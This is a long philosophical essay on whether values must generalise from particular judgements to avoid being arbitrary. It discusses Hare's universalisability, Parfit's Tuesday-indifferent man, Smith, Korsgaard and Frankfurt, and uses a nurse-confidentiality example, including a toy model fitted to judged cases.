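# Must Values Generalise from Particular Judgements to Avoid Being Arbitrary?

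## What it means for a value to be particular, general or arbitrary

Moral generalisation is the step from verdicts on single cases to a rule, or some other pattern, that covers further cases. People often take this step, as when they decide that one nurse should not have repeated a patient's secret and conclude that nurses should keep secrets. Philosophers disagree about whether the step is compulsory. One tradition, which owes most to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, holds that a judgement is arbitrary if the person who makes it will not extend it to similar cases. Others reply that sound judgement does not require general principles, and some regard the preference for generality as one value among many, which a person may or may not hold. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a practical version of the problem when they fit a computer model to human verdicts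 on example cases and then rely on it in cases that nobody has judged.

Much of the disagreement comes from words with several meanings, which one example can separate. A nurse has learnt something from a patient in confidence and must decide whether to disclose it. Four yes-or-no features describe each case: whether someone else is in danger, whether the patient has agreed to disclosure, whether the law requires it, and whether the patient is the nurse's relative. There are therefore sixteen possible kinds of case. A *particular judgement* is a verdict on one case, such as "this nurse should not have told". A *value specification* is anything that assigns verdicts or scores to cases, including cases nobody has judged. It might be a sentence in a code of conduct, a table with sixteen rows, or a trained model.

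### Universal and general

The Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare (1919–2002) distinguished universal principles from general ones, a distinction that the everyday word "general" obscures. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) called a principle universal if it has the logical form "for every..." and contains no singular terms, meaning names or other expressions that pick out one individual. He defined generality as the opposite of specificity, so it comes in degrees, while universality does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* illustrates these degrees with three universal rules: "Always tell the truth" is more general than "Always give true evidence", which is more general than "Always give true evidence on oath".

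"Never tell" is both universal and general. A code that forbids disclosure but lists ten exceptions, each a precise combination of the four features, is also universal, because it names no particular person or institution, but it is very specific. "Protect Anna's secrets" is neither universal nor general. "Nobody at St Mary's Hospital may ever tell" is general but not universal, because it covers a great many cases but names a particular hospital. Hare's son John, also a philosopher, allows for judgements of this sort, and Moral Apologetics' *Chapter 6, John Hare’s Moral Gap, “Reducing the Demand* gives the example "all Americans are morally good".

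Specific rules usually begin as general ones. Someone says that all acts of a certain kind are wrong, and a critic describes an act of that kind which the speaker does not think wrong. Bennett, in *Moral Argument*, observes that critics can usually do this easily when the description is short, because most people do not accept short universal principles without qualification. The rule "Never tell", for example, acquires an exception when a patient announces a plan to kill his neighbour. The amended rule is less general but just as universal. Hare made the same point in an example quoted in *Hare's Error*, where "Never kill people" is as universal as a longer version that makes exceptions for self-defence, adultery and judicial execution.

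Hare thought that people need fairly general principles, for practical rather than logical reasons. Nobody can learn a principle beyond a certain complexity. A principle can also guide people only if it is general enough to fit many situations, since no two match in every detail. A driver, for example, could not work out afresh at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. These are reasons to learn and use general rules, but they leave open whether the right answer in a hard case is itself general. Hare allowed the principles of careful, unhurried moral thinking to be as specific as you like.

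Universality is also easy to confuse with impartiality. Take the rule that each nurse should protect her own relatives' secrets, whatever the danger to others. With *n* standing for nurses and *p* for patients, it and the rule about Anna look like this:

$$\forall n\,\forall p\;\big(\text{Relative}(p,n)\rightarrow\neg\text{MayTell}(n,p)\big)$$

$$\forall n\;\neg\text{MayTell}(n,\text{Anna})$$

The second formula contains a name, but the first does not, because "her own" picks out different people for different nurses. The rule about relatives is therefore universal, though openly partial. To *universalise* it, a nurse has to accept the same verdict whoever occupies each role. If she may keep quiet about her dangerous brother, then another nurse may keep quiet about her own brother when he threatens the first nurse. The first nurse may find this hard to accept, but she can accept it without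 contradicting herself. *Freedom and reason* (Hare, 1963) treats the demand for universality as a thesis of logic from which nothing substantially moral follows, although Hare came to argue that it has substantial moral consequences when combined with his other claims about moral language.

### Four senses of "arbitrary"

Merriam-Webster's legal definition of *arbitrary* covers four senses: depending on a judge's discretion, involving the unrestrained exercise of power, based on preference or prejudice rather than reason, and coming about seemingly at random. Each is a different complaint when applied to a moral value.

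Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that there is no reason for it at all. *Unwanted Arbitrariness* (Bruers, 2023) defines arbitrary choice strictly, as selecting one option from a set without any rule that determines the selection, so nothing explains why that option was chosen over another. A nurse who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep each secret chooses in this way. In milder cases, there are reasons, but they don't settle the choice. *The Ideals of the Rule of Law* (Grant, 2017) finds an element of arbitrariness in any choice that reason leaves underdetermined, for instance between values that share no common measure. A nurse who weighs her patient's trust against a neighbour's safety, and cannot find that either outweighs the other, has plenty of reasons but must still choose without one that decides between them.

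People can also be called arbitrary for treating like cases differently. Suppose the nurse keeps the secrets of patients in even-numbered beds and discloses everyone else's. She follows her rule faithfully, but bed numbers are irrelevant to whether she should keep a secret. Bruers gives the example of a bus passenger whose rule is "If you are white, you may take the seat". The rule is perfectly definite, but its condition is arbitrary. He deals with such rules by demanding a further rule that justifies choosing the first. It is simpler to say that a distinction is arbitrary when no relevant difference supports it, and "arbitrary" on its own will have that meaning from here on. In legal scholarship, *Arbitrariness as Discrimination* analyses irrelevant distinctions between people as arbitrary or irrational, while noting that most anti-discrimination laws do not equate non-discrimination with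 non-arbitrariness. The philosopher Derek Parfit's imaginary man who dreads future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday seems to draw such a distinction within his own desires.

The complaint that a rule is arbitrary relies on a view about which facts are relevant, and is only as sound as that view. Everyone agrees that danger to others is relevant to the nurse's decision and that bed numbers are not. People who disagree about whether kinship is relevant will also disagree about whether the rule on relatives is arbitrary, and no definition of "arbitrary" will settle the matter.

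"Arbitrary" can also mean that a value is a contingent product of history. The nurse believes in strict confidentiality because her first hospital drilled it into her, and she would think otherwise if she had trained elsewhere. Hare accepted that moral intuitions come from upbringing and past decisions, and he concluded that they do not justify themselves, since one can always ask whether the upbringing was a good one. That seems right. The nurse's training gives her a reason to check her belief, but it can't be enough to discredit it, because every value people hold has some such history and would be discredited too.

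Finally, a value may be arbitrary because someone's will imposes it. The ward manager forbids all disclosure and, when the nurses ask why, answers that she is in charge. Endicott (2014), in *The Coxford Lecture*, says that "Because I said so" may be all the justification a parent needs when deciding what a child gets to eat, although the same form of power would be tyranny in a political community. Ahmed, in *Arbitrary Power*, ties the idea more closely to tyranny by defining arbitrary power as power set up to express the traits of a caricature tyrant. Bruers separates this fault from the previous ones by deriving two prohibitions from his principle, one on discrimination and one on dictatorship.

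A value can be arbitrary in one of these ways without being arbitrary in the others. The nurse from the strict hospital can give a reason for her view (patients who fear exposure stay away from doctors), she applies it to every patient alike, and nobody forces it on her. Her view is arbitrary only in that its history is contingent. Suppose the manager issued her order after careful thought and it covers all patients equally. The order then has good reasons behind it and draws no irrelevant distinctions, but the nurses who obey it are still subject to her will. The nurse with the even-numbered beds may have invented her rule freely and be able to explain it at length, say by a theory about lucky numbers, but she treats like patients differently. Another nurse might care that people keep secrets and apply this to all patients, but have no further reason to offer.

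Courts have confused these meanings. India's constitution guarantees equality before the law, which rules out some arbitrary distinctions between people. Endicott argues that the Supreme Court of India, in a 2012 judgment on telecom licences, stretched this guarantee into a ban on every kind of arbitrariness, including corrupt allocation that does not deny anyone equality. Philosophers confuse the meanings too. Moral realists hold that there are moral truths in a demanding sense, anti-realists deny it, and critics have accused both camps of making moral choice arbitrary. Ingram, in *Realism, Anti-Realism, and Arbitrariness in Ethics*, finds that the two camps often speak at cross-purposes because they associate different intuitions with the word "arbitrary".

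### No moral difference without some other difference

Nearly all parties accept that particular judgements are constrained by the principle that two cases cannot differ morally if they are exactly alike in every other respect. Philosophers call this *supervenience*, and say that the moral facts supervene on the other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces it with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible for a second embezzlement to be right if it matches the first in every other respect, including the sum, the method, the clients' trust and all the consequences. Even someone who doubts that there are moral facts can accept a version of the principle about people's judgements, which says that anyone who gives different moral verdicts on two cases she believes to be identical in all other respects makes a mistake.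 Philosophers still argue about which facts the moral facts supervene on and what kind of necessity supervenience involves.

This requirement is much weaker than it sounds, because it concerns all the other facts about a case, and the four features of the nurse's case are only a few of them. If the nurse discloses in one case and keeps silent in another with the same four answers, she may still be consistent, because the second patient was a child, for example, or the danger was slight. The cases must differ in some way, but the difference need not be on the list. Supervenience does not require universality either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is compatible with the view that everyone ought always to do what I want. On that view, two cases that match in every respect, including what I want, get the same verdict.

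It also doesn't supply a rule that anyone could use. If the moral facts depend on the other facts with strict necessity, then some statement of the form "an act is wrong if and only if it is B" is true, but B may be an endless list of complete descriptions of possible worlds, joined by "or". Critics of moral principles, among them Jonathan Dancy and Margaret Little, object that such a list explains nothing and that nobody could act on it. The nurse's table is a small example. If the verdicts in its sixteen rows were filled in at random, they would still depend entirely on the four features.

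### Learning a value specification from examples

So far people have written the rules. A *learned value specification* comes from a procedure that fits it to example judgements. Suppose a panel of experienced nurses judges the eight kinds of case in which the patient is not a relative. The panel permits disclosure if there is danger to someone else, agreement or a legal requirement, and forbids it otherwise. It gives its eight verdicts without ever stating this rule.

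A developer sets aside two of the eight cases, the one with only danger and agreement and the one with only agreement and a legal requirement. The other six are the *training examples*. The developer then picks a form for the specification, with numbers that the procedure can adjust. A simple form gives each feature a weight, adds up the weights of the features present, and permits disclosure if the total exceeds a threshold. All the numbers start at zero. The procedure runs through the six cases, and after each wrong verdict it nudges the threshold and the weights of the features present in that case towards the right answer. It stops when all six verdicts are right. Modern AI models take in text rather than four answers and have far more adjustable numbers, but training them also involves adjusting numbers to reduce mismatches.

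The two cases that the developer set aside are *held-out cases*. The panel has judged them but the procedure has never seen them, so they can test whether the specification has picked up a pattern or only stored six answers. The specification is bound to pass this test. The case with no features present has a total of zero and must come out as forbidden, so the threshold cannot be below zero. Each of the three features permits disclosure on its own, so each weight is above the threshold, and the sum of any two must be above it too. This success depends largely on the form chosen for the specification. If it were instead a table that could hold any verdict in each of its sixteen rows, 1,024 different tables would agree with all six training examples, and those examples would not settle either held-out case.

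Now a nurse asks about her brother. No relative appeared in training, so her case is *out of distribution*, meaning that it differs in kind from the cases on which the developer trained the specification. The procedure only adjusts the weights of features that are present, so the weight for kinship has stayed at zero and the specification treats her brother like a stranger. That may be correct, but the panel never considered it, and the two held-out cases are no evidence either way because they also involved only strangers. Hare described the same difficulty in people. Any new situation differs from earlier ones in some respects, and if the differences are relevant, principles learnt from the earlier ones may not suit it.

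Arguments about generalisation often conflate three questions. The first is whether a value must be universal, so that anyone who holds it must accept the same verdict when the roles are exchanged. The second is whether it must be general, so that ten exceptions count against a rule even when each looks right. The third is whether a value specification's success in extending beyond the cases it was fitted to is any reason to trust it in cases that nobody has judged.

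## Whether a desire must be universal to be rational

People can want things, such as a cold shower or a painless operation, without making a moral judgement or thinking that anyone else ought to want them. If even these desires must be universal to be rational, the demand for universality covers everything people care about, not only their morals. Much of the argument over that demand starts from two imaginary men whose desires look plainly crazy.

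### Parfit's two cases

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, described a man who cares greatly about the quality of his future experiences, and equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. He would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday, although when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit called this pattern Future-Tuesday-Indifference. He also described a man who gives generously when a fire or flood strikes people less than a mile from his home, but gives nothing to victims a mile and a quarter away. He called this pattern Within-a-Mile-Altruism.

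Parfit took care to close off explanations that would make sense of these preferences. The Tuesday man knows that the operation will hurt more, that he himself will suffer it, and that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar. People sometimes have grounds for choosing the worse of two pains, such as penance, or a wish to toughen themselves, but he has none. Nor has the altruist adopted the mile as a policy to keep his giving within limits. He really does care less about people on the far side of it. The argument against both men runs as follows:

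1. The man's concern changes at a line, which falls at the edge of Tuesday or one mile from his house.
2. Nothing relevant differs across the line. Tuesday's pain is just as bad and just as much his own, and the distant stranger suffers as much as the near one.
3. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains, or to care much less about one of two sufferers, when no relevant difference supports doing so.
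4. Both men are therefore irrational.

Parfit located the fault in a property that is "purely positional" and also draws an arbitrary line. A positional property concerns when or where something happens, not what it is like. Both parts matter because many people care less about more distant pains, a bias that is also positional, but their concern fades gradually. Parfit left the rationality of this bias open for a later chapter. He also imagined a man who cares fully about the next twelve months and half as much about everything after. Offered two weeks of pain in eleven months' time or three weeks in thirteen months' time, this man counts the three weeks as one and a half and chooses them. His only explanation is that they are more than a year away, and Parfit found it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it came in week 53 rather than week 52.

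Parfit called the within-a-mile altruist irrational, even though this person helps many people. He did not call it irrational to care more about one's own community, and he thought that a man who cares only about himself, though deplorable, may not be irrational either. So the charge of irrationality depends on how a person's concerns fit together, not on how much good a desire does.

Followers of David Hume reject the third premise because they think reason can criticise a desire only when it rests on a mistaken belief. The second premise relies on a view about which differences are relevant. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (Chappell, 2007) describes the Tuesday man as failing to treat like cases alike, and suggests that his desires would be more coherent if he extended to Tuesdays the concern he has for other days. One commenter objected that the same reasoning would require him to keep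 extending his concern, from all his days to all people, then to all organisms, then to emotions other than happiness, until he preferred nothing to anything else. The reply, which appears to be Chappell's, was that the answer depends on which distinctions really matter, and that the one between happiness and misery surely does. That seems right, but it means that coherence alone does not show that the Tuesday man is irrational, because his critic must already believe that misery matters and the day of the week doesn't.

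Arbitrary choices are often harmless. Another commenter imagined someone who packs all his unpleasant business into Tuesdays to get it over with, though Thursdays would have done as well. Chappell's post objects only to arbitrary ultimate ends, because a person may adopt an arbitrary means when nothing favours one over another, but indifference to future Tuesdays is not a means to anything.

### Whether a Tuesday-indifferent person could be coherent

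The philosopher Sharon Street, who holds that a person's reasons depend on what that person values, defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, she distinguishes two versions of the story. In the first, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for his Tuesday self to suffer, and on Tuesday he tries to undo the arrangement. His different stages work against one another, almost as if a new person took over his body each week, so it is hard to tell whether he is being irrational or merely treating someone else badly.

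Street's defence relies on the other version, in which the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent throughout Tuesday. He feels the sensation but does not mind being in pain, much as a Buddhist monk might stay detached from the heat of hot coals. Once we imagine him in detail, his indifference on Monday to Tuesday's pain looks less foolish, because he will be calm when the pain comes.

Sobel writes in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that Parfit distinguished disliking a sensation one is having now from wanting not to be in the state of having a disliked sensation, and held that the state is bad only if one dislikes the sensation. If Indy has stopped disliking the sensation, he is not in agony, and he has never preferred the worse of two pains. If he still dislikes it and has only lost the wish to be rid of it, then on Parfit's account his state is still bad, and the original question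 about his indifference remains.

Chappell argues that Indy is not a genuine example of someone who cares about Tuesday as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon with no calendar, he might notice one day that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. His preferences follow a difference in his experience that merely happens to coincide with a day of the week. Someone who cared about Tuesday as such would have the same psychology all week, so if he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, pain would feel as terrible as it does on any Wednesday.

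Chappell then offers Indy a choice that distinguishes the two characters. On Tuesday, a machine can give him the complete experience of intense suffering, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself. Or he can wait until Wednesday and have the machine inflict only moderate suffering. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses the intense suffering, he is indifferent to it, but he no longer has the calm that made him seem reasonable.

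This dilemma shows that Street made her character sympathetic by changing what he experiences, but it doesn't identify a rational requirement that the genuine Tuesday man breaks. He has no false beliefs, and his preferences need not contradict one another. Chappell openly appeals to intuition in judging him. Someone who shares Street's view of reasons can agree that the man is very strange, be glad not to resemble him, and still deny that he has made a mistake.

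The case matters because Parfit later used future agony to argue against every theory on which a person's reasons depend on his desires. He argued that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, even someone who has no present desire that this would serve, and that desire-based theories cannot explain why. Sobel agrees that we all have such a reason but thinks these theories can explain it. Their defenders already give most weight to desires that are well informed about their objects, and nobody is better informed about a sensation than the person having it. If this explanation works, we can fault the Tuesday man without appealing to universality, because he disregards a dislike that he knows he will have.

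### Whether universality removes the fault

The Tuesday man's desire remains just as odd if he makes it universal. Suppose he wants everyone to ignore pain that will fall on a future Tuesday, and is content for other people to schedule their operations as he does. "Tuesday" is arguably not a universal term, since a day counts as a Tuesday only by its place in one particular calendar. But he could instead ignore pain on every seventh day of a person's life, counted from birth, and his desire would then refer to no particular person, place or date.

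The altruist can also state his concern as a universal rule: "Let everyone care about those who live within a mile of their own home." This is universal in the same way as the rule about nurses and their relatives. He can accept it with the roles exchanged, provided he agrees that a stranger a mile and a quarter away need not care if the altruist's house burns down, but the one-mile limit is still arbitrary.

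A desire also doesn't become irrational by being about a particular thing. Parfit borrowed an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which someone simply likes the idea of there being parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some aboard the next rocket. Parfit called this "an excellent whim", though it is about one particular object and the person need not want parsley on other barren rocks. He also exempted the desires involved in physical pleasure and pain from the charge of irrationality. He loved cold showers and others hate them, but nobody is being irrational. The Tuesday man is irrational because he makes a distinction that nothing relevant supports, and people can build such distinctions into universal desires as easily as into desires that name a person or a place.

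### Smith's requirement and love for one child

The philosopher Michael Smith has given the demand for universality a more careful form. He believes that reasons depend on what people would desire after informed and rational deliberation, and Smith (2009), in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, finds Parfit's arguments against this view wanting. Anyone who holds it needs an account of how deliberation can correct desires, and not just beliefs. In *Beyond the Error Theory*, a 2010 essay from which Fyfe (2016), in *Michael Smith*, quotes the relevant passage, Smith considers a candidate that he draws from Hare's work on moral judgement. It applies to *intrinsic desires*, which are desires for something for its own sake. If someone has an intrinsic desire that *p*, rationality requires one of two things. Either *p* is itself suitably universal, or the desire that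 *p* can be satisfied consistently with desires that have suitably universal contents. In symbols:

$$\mathrm{RR}\big(D(p)\rightarrow(U(p)\lor C(p))\big)$$

Here *D(p)* means that the person intrinsically desires that *p*, *U(p)* means that *p* is suitably universal, and *C(p)* means that satisfying the desire is consistent with satisfying desires whose contents are suitably universal. RR stands for "rationality requires" and applies to the whole conditional, so a person who violates the requirement can comply by giving up the desire.

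Suppose a father wants his daughter Mia to flourish. His desire is not universal in content, because it names Mia. Rephrasing it as "that my child flourish" doesn't help, since "my" refers to him. He could have a universal desire, such as that every child flourish or that every parent look after her own child, but neither is his love for Mia. If Mia fell gravely ill while every other child in the world thrived, he would be desperate, even though a desire for children to flourish would be very nearly satisfied.

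His love therefore has to qualify through the consistency clause. It is consistent with a desire that every child flourish, since Mia can flourish while all the others do too, but whether that is enough depends on which universal desires count. If a desire need only be consistent with just one universal desire, the clause excludes almost nothing. A wish that Mia should suffer would pass, because it is consistent with a wish that everyone should suffer. If a desire must be consistent with every possible universal desire, nothing of interest passes, since Mia's flourishing is inconsistent with a wish that no child should flourish. The sensible reading counts only the universal desires that a rational person would have, but to apply it we must already know which desires those are.

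The word "suitably" raises the same difficulty. Fyfe takes a suitably universal content to be one that mentions no particulars. If that is all the word means, it adds nothing to "universal", and the man who ignores every seventh day of life satisfies the requirement. If "suitably" is meant to exclude him, it must mean something like "drawing only relevant distinctions", and then relevance replaces universality as the test of whether a desire is rational. Someone might also interpret the word broadly enough for Mia to meet the requirement, on the ground that parenthood is a relevant relation, but that too would be a judgement about relevance.

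Fyfe, who rejects the requirement, offers a counterexample. A man who approves of his own wish to marry Sam need not approve of the same wish in other people. A commenter on his post replied that the man should spell out the conditions of his approval, for instance that Sam returns his love, and can then approve of the wish in anyone who meets them. This is a fair reply, but it concerns the man's judgement about his desire and doesn't change the desire itself. Mia's father can likewise make the universal judgement that every parent may love her own child best, and still want Mia in particular to flourish.

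The requirement that rational desires be universal also gives morality less support than its origins might suggest. On Fyfe's account of the essay, universality leads to a desire to satisfy everybody's desires only when combined with the principle that anyone who vividly imagines another person's position must take on that person's desires.

### From coherent desires to ideal agents

Smith had defended a more ambitious view in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). On this view, as Strandberg (2024) explains in *Smith on the Practicality and Objectivity of Moral Judgments*, what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Correct deliberation includes making her desires into the most coherent and unified set possible, so a desire is justified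 by fitting into such a set.

Chappell shows how this might work with an amoralist, a man who rejects morality but values himself and a few friends as ends in themselves. A general desire for human well-being would help to explain and justify these narrower concerns, and adding it would make his desires more unified. He therefore has some reason to care about strangers. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, denies a step this argument needs, arguing that people can deliberate rationally without making their desires systematically justifiable. One could also regard the wish for a unified set of values as just one more preference. Mia's father would probably not think that his love for her needs support from a general fondness for children.

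Smith pointed out that two people might each have desires that are general, coherent and unified, and still want quite different things. He thought that if reasons varied with such differences, they would be arbitrary and so not really reasons, because arbitrariness "always undermines normativity" (Smith 1997, quoted by Strandberg). This differs from Parfit's complaint, which was about desires that draw irrelevant distinctions. Someone who has built her life around music need not be drawing any irrelevant distinction. Her desires are arbitrary only in that she might have had others, which is true of everyone.

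Smith claimed that all fully rational agents would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why this convergence had to include every possible rational being, not just actual people. If everyone alive happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would still be an accident, since a different population might have agreed on something else.

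David Sobel questioned this convergence in a 1999 article, *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* People who become better informed and more coherent still start from the desires they already have. Even if the musician and a devoted mountaineer knew all the facts and had coherent desires, it is hard to see why they would want the same life. Smith dealt with simple tastes by counting them among a person's circumstances, so that rational agents can all agree that someone who prefers beer should have beer. But the more of a person's desires count as circumstances, the less substantial this agreement becomes. If a cruel man's taste for cruelty counted as a circumstance, everyone could agree on what he should do, but their agreement would do nothing to support morality.

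Smith now accepts that his argument for convergence fails. It relied on *reflective equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and judgements to one another until they fit. In 1994 he expected people who reasoned this way to reach the same beliefs about what is desirable. He expected their desires to follow, since a person whose desires ignore her own beliefs about what is desirable is to that extent incoherent. In 2024 he asks us to imagine two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger becomes a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, which means roughly that he bases duties on principles that people could justify to one another. Each has examined the other's premises and rejected them on grounds that satisfy him. We would already have to know what is desirable to say which of them began from bad premises, but Smith had wanted convergence to establish whether anything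 is desirable. He had earlier proposed disqualifying reasoners guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he could not define these faults without assuming the answer.

His replacement starts from what it is to be an agent. Some kinds of thing have a built-in standard of success. For example, a parasite is a better parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. Smith thinks agents are such a kind, because they form beliefs about how to get what they want and then act on them. An ideal agent robustly does what she has most reason to do, meaning that she would still do it if her circumstances were somewhat different. Smith compares rival accounts of this ideal by how little they assume and how robust they make an ideal agent's success.

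On the Humean account, an ideal agent has coherent and suitably general desires, full knowledge of the means to satisfy them, and self-control. Smith objects that she may still fail to get what she wants, because acting on her desires at twenty may prevent her from satisfying those she will have at forty, and other people may interfere at any time. On his own account, ideal agents therefore also have an intrinsic desire that all agents have the capacities to learn how to satisfy their desires and to do so, and another not to interfere with anyone's use of those capacities. An agent who lacks either desire is open to rational criticism, however coherent her other desires are.

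Every possible ideal agent has the two desires, so ideal agents still converge to that extent. Beyond those desires, people may want different things and live differently. Smith says he was wrong in 1994 to insist that non-moral reasons must not be arbitrary, because the arbitrariness of people's other desires allows them to choose how to live.

Smith does not apply the new account to Parfit's two men, but it changes the case against them. The within-a-mile altruist can be criticised for leaving people out, but so can a man whose concern fades gradually to nothing, with no sharp line. If the Tuesday man's preferences change at midnight, his plan frustrates what his later self will want. That counts against the plan even if sparing his later self would mean a little pain on Wednesday. This objection doesn't apply if he is calm on Tuesdays, like Indy. Mia's father may love her as he does, provided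 he also wants other agents to have the capacities they need and doesn't trample on them for her sake. Smith still requires desires to be "suitably general", without saying how general that is, but he allows that the pressure to generalise may not apply to every intrinsic desire.

The new account also distinguishes a desire that every ideal agent has from a desire whose content is universal. Every ideal agent has the desire not to interfere, but each wants that *she* should not interfere, so the content of the desire is not universal. A theory can therefore hold that all rational beings share certain desires without requiring the content of those desires to be free of particulars.

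Smith concedes that he has not shown his account to be the best one, and that it leaves the content and weight of the two desires very vague. His comparison with the Humean account also has a problem, because his ideal agents live among other ideal agents, while the Humean's ideal agent may have hostile neighbours. We would therefore expect Smith's agents to succeed more reliably. Smith can answer that on his view hostile neighbours would be open to criticism and could restrain themselves through self-control. But this doesn't protect anyone whose neighbours have no self-control. And a woman who doesn't care about strangers could agree that agents in general would be more secure if everyone cared, and still ask why her own lack of concern is a failure of reason.

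### Korsgaard on willing without a universal maxim

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in Kant's tradition, argues for universality from the nature of choice. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she criticises what she calls particularistic willing. Someone wills in this way when they act on a maxim, a principle that links an act to its purpose, but take it to apply to the present occasion and have no implications for any other, real or possible.

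Korsgaard's argument starts from the difference between doing something and merely being moved to do it. When a person acts, she herself causes what happens, and not just some impulse inside her. She must therefore be able to stand back from her impulses and choose whether to act on them, which Korsgaard thinks she does by adopting a principle as her own. If her principle covers only this impulse at this moment, endorsing the impulse seems to be no more than having it and giving way to it. Tomorrow she may endorse another, with nothing to connect the two choices. Over time there are only impulses, and nobody who chose among them. Korsgaard concludes that particularistic willing is not willing at all.

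Korsgaard requires only that a maxim be *provisionally universal*. The person takes it to hold in every similar case unless a good reason for an exception comes up, so she needs a reason to change her mind. The argument also covers only one person's choices over time. To show that my reasons must count for you too, Korsgaard relies on a separate argument that reasons are by nature shareable.

### Acting once from love

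Suppose Leah, out of love, gives her savings to an old friend, David, whose shop is failing. When asked whether she would do the same again, or whether other people in her position should, she says she has no policy. If Korsgaard is right, either Leah has committed herself to more than she admits or she didn't really choose to help.

Bernard Williams, in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), gave a famous reason for taking Leah's side. He discussed a man who can rescue only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If the man is moved by the thought that she is his wife and that in such situations one may save one's wife, he has had "one thought too many". Harry Frankfurt, in *The Reasons of Love* (2004), went further and suggested that the man should jump in without thinking at all. Korsgaard has a good reply to both. Her claim is about what people are committed to when they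 act, and they can be committed to maxims they never spell out. But Williams also thought that deep attachments give people their reasons for going on with life, and without them it is hard to see why anyone would bother with principles. If so, Leah's love doesn't need a principle to authorise it.

Frankfurt's account of love raises a problem for the maxim itself. He describes love as concern for a particular person rather than for that person's qualities, so nobody else can be a substitute, however similar. A maxim of helping friends with certain qualities would apply equally to an exact double of David whom Leah had never met. She could avoid this by resolving to help David when he is in serious trouble. That maxim covers other occasions, which appears to be all Korsgaard's argument about impulses requires, but it names David, so it is not universal. Korsgaard could replace the name with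 a relation, such as "a friend with whom one has shared many years", and Leah may well agree that other people should help friends of that sort. But to show that Leah *must* agree, Korsgaard needs her separate argument about shareable reasons.

Leah might refuse even the maxim with David's name in it. But if she claims that his trouble and her love for him would count for nothing tomorrow, with everything else unchanged, it is hard to believe that they were her reasons today. Korsgaard seems to be right about this. Frankfurt would agree that something must last, but he would look for it in Leah's will rather than in a principle. On his account, loving someone means having a will so settled that one cannot bring oneself to neglect that person, and this makes the act Leah's own rather than a passing impulse. She can therefore help David once without making a policy of it, but if she has stopped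 caring about him by the morning for no reason, she did not help him out of love.

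## Whether a moral rule must be universalised

Leah could give David her savings without claiming that anyone ought to do such a thing. But Hare thought that a moral "ought", such as "I ought to help David", commits the speaker to the same verdict on every case with the same universal features, including cases in which the speaker has a different role. He tried to build a method for testing moral rules from this thesis and some further assumptions.

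### A debtor who is also a creditor

Hare's best-known example is about three people and two debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors have their debtors imprisoned for not paying. Lemasters, in *Hare on Universalizability*, follows B as he considers having A locked up:

1. B judges that he ought to put A in prison for not paying.
2. He must then accept that anyone in his position ought to imprison a debtor who does not pay.
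3. C is in that position towards B, so B must accept that C ought to imprison him.
4. To accept this is to accept the instruction "Let C put me into prison".
5. B hates the thought of prison and cannot sincerely accept that instruction.
6. B must therefore give up the judgement he started with.

The second step is universalisability. Hare held that any word with descriptive meaning follows a universal rule, so someone who calls a shirt red must call anything exactly like it red. He thought moral words also apply to things because of their features. The fourth step uses what he called *prescriptivity*, which means that anyone who sincerely accepts that an act ought to be done also accepts an imperative to do it. Many readers immediately object that people often admit they ought to do something and then don't do it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hare's first reply was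 that such people either can't bring themselves to act or are using "ought" in a weakened sense.

B's principle also covers an imagined case in which he is the debtor, and Hare thought that B should test it there, whether or not he really owes anyone money. We should ask B what he says now about a case in which he is the one facing prison. If we ask what he *would* say if he were A, he can answer that this is only what he would say, and that he thinks otherwise now.

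B can resist Hare's argument in several ways. He can say that "ought" applies only to himself, or that it carries no instruction to act, though Hare replied that B would then no longer be making a moral judgement in the ordinary sense. He can point to a difference between the two debts, provided he would still count it as relevant if it worked against him. Or he can decline to make any moral judgement about A and still have him locked up. Hare accepted that his argument can't prevent this. If the argument succeeds, B must drop the claim that he ought to imprison A, but it does not prove that he ought not to.

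### Weighing everyone's preferences

So far B has considered only whether he could accept prison himself. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to show that the same logic requires people to give equal weight to the preferences of everyone affected. Someone who says "ought" prescribes for every situation of a certain kind, whichever role he has in it. Hare thought the word "I" does not tie a speaker to any set of characteristics, so B must treat A's position as one he could occupy. He also thought that part of supposing "I am A" is endorsing what A wants for that situation. B therefore ends up with a preference on behalf of each person involved, and must balance these preferences as he would balance conflicting wishes of his own.

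Suppose B's wish to enforce the debt has a strength of 4 and A's aversion to prison has a strength of 9 (the numbers are invented). B should then leave A alone. But if three creditors each have a wish of strength 4 that only A's imprisonment would satisfy, their total is 12, and A should go to prison. Hare's method has become a form of utilitarianism in which the right act is the one that most satisfies preferences, weighted by strength.

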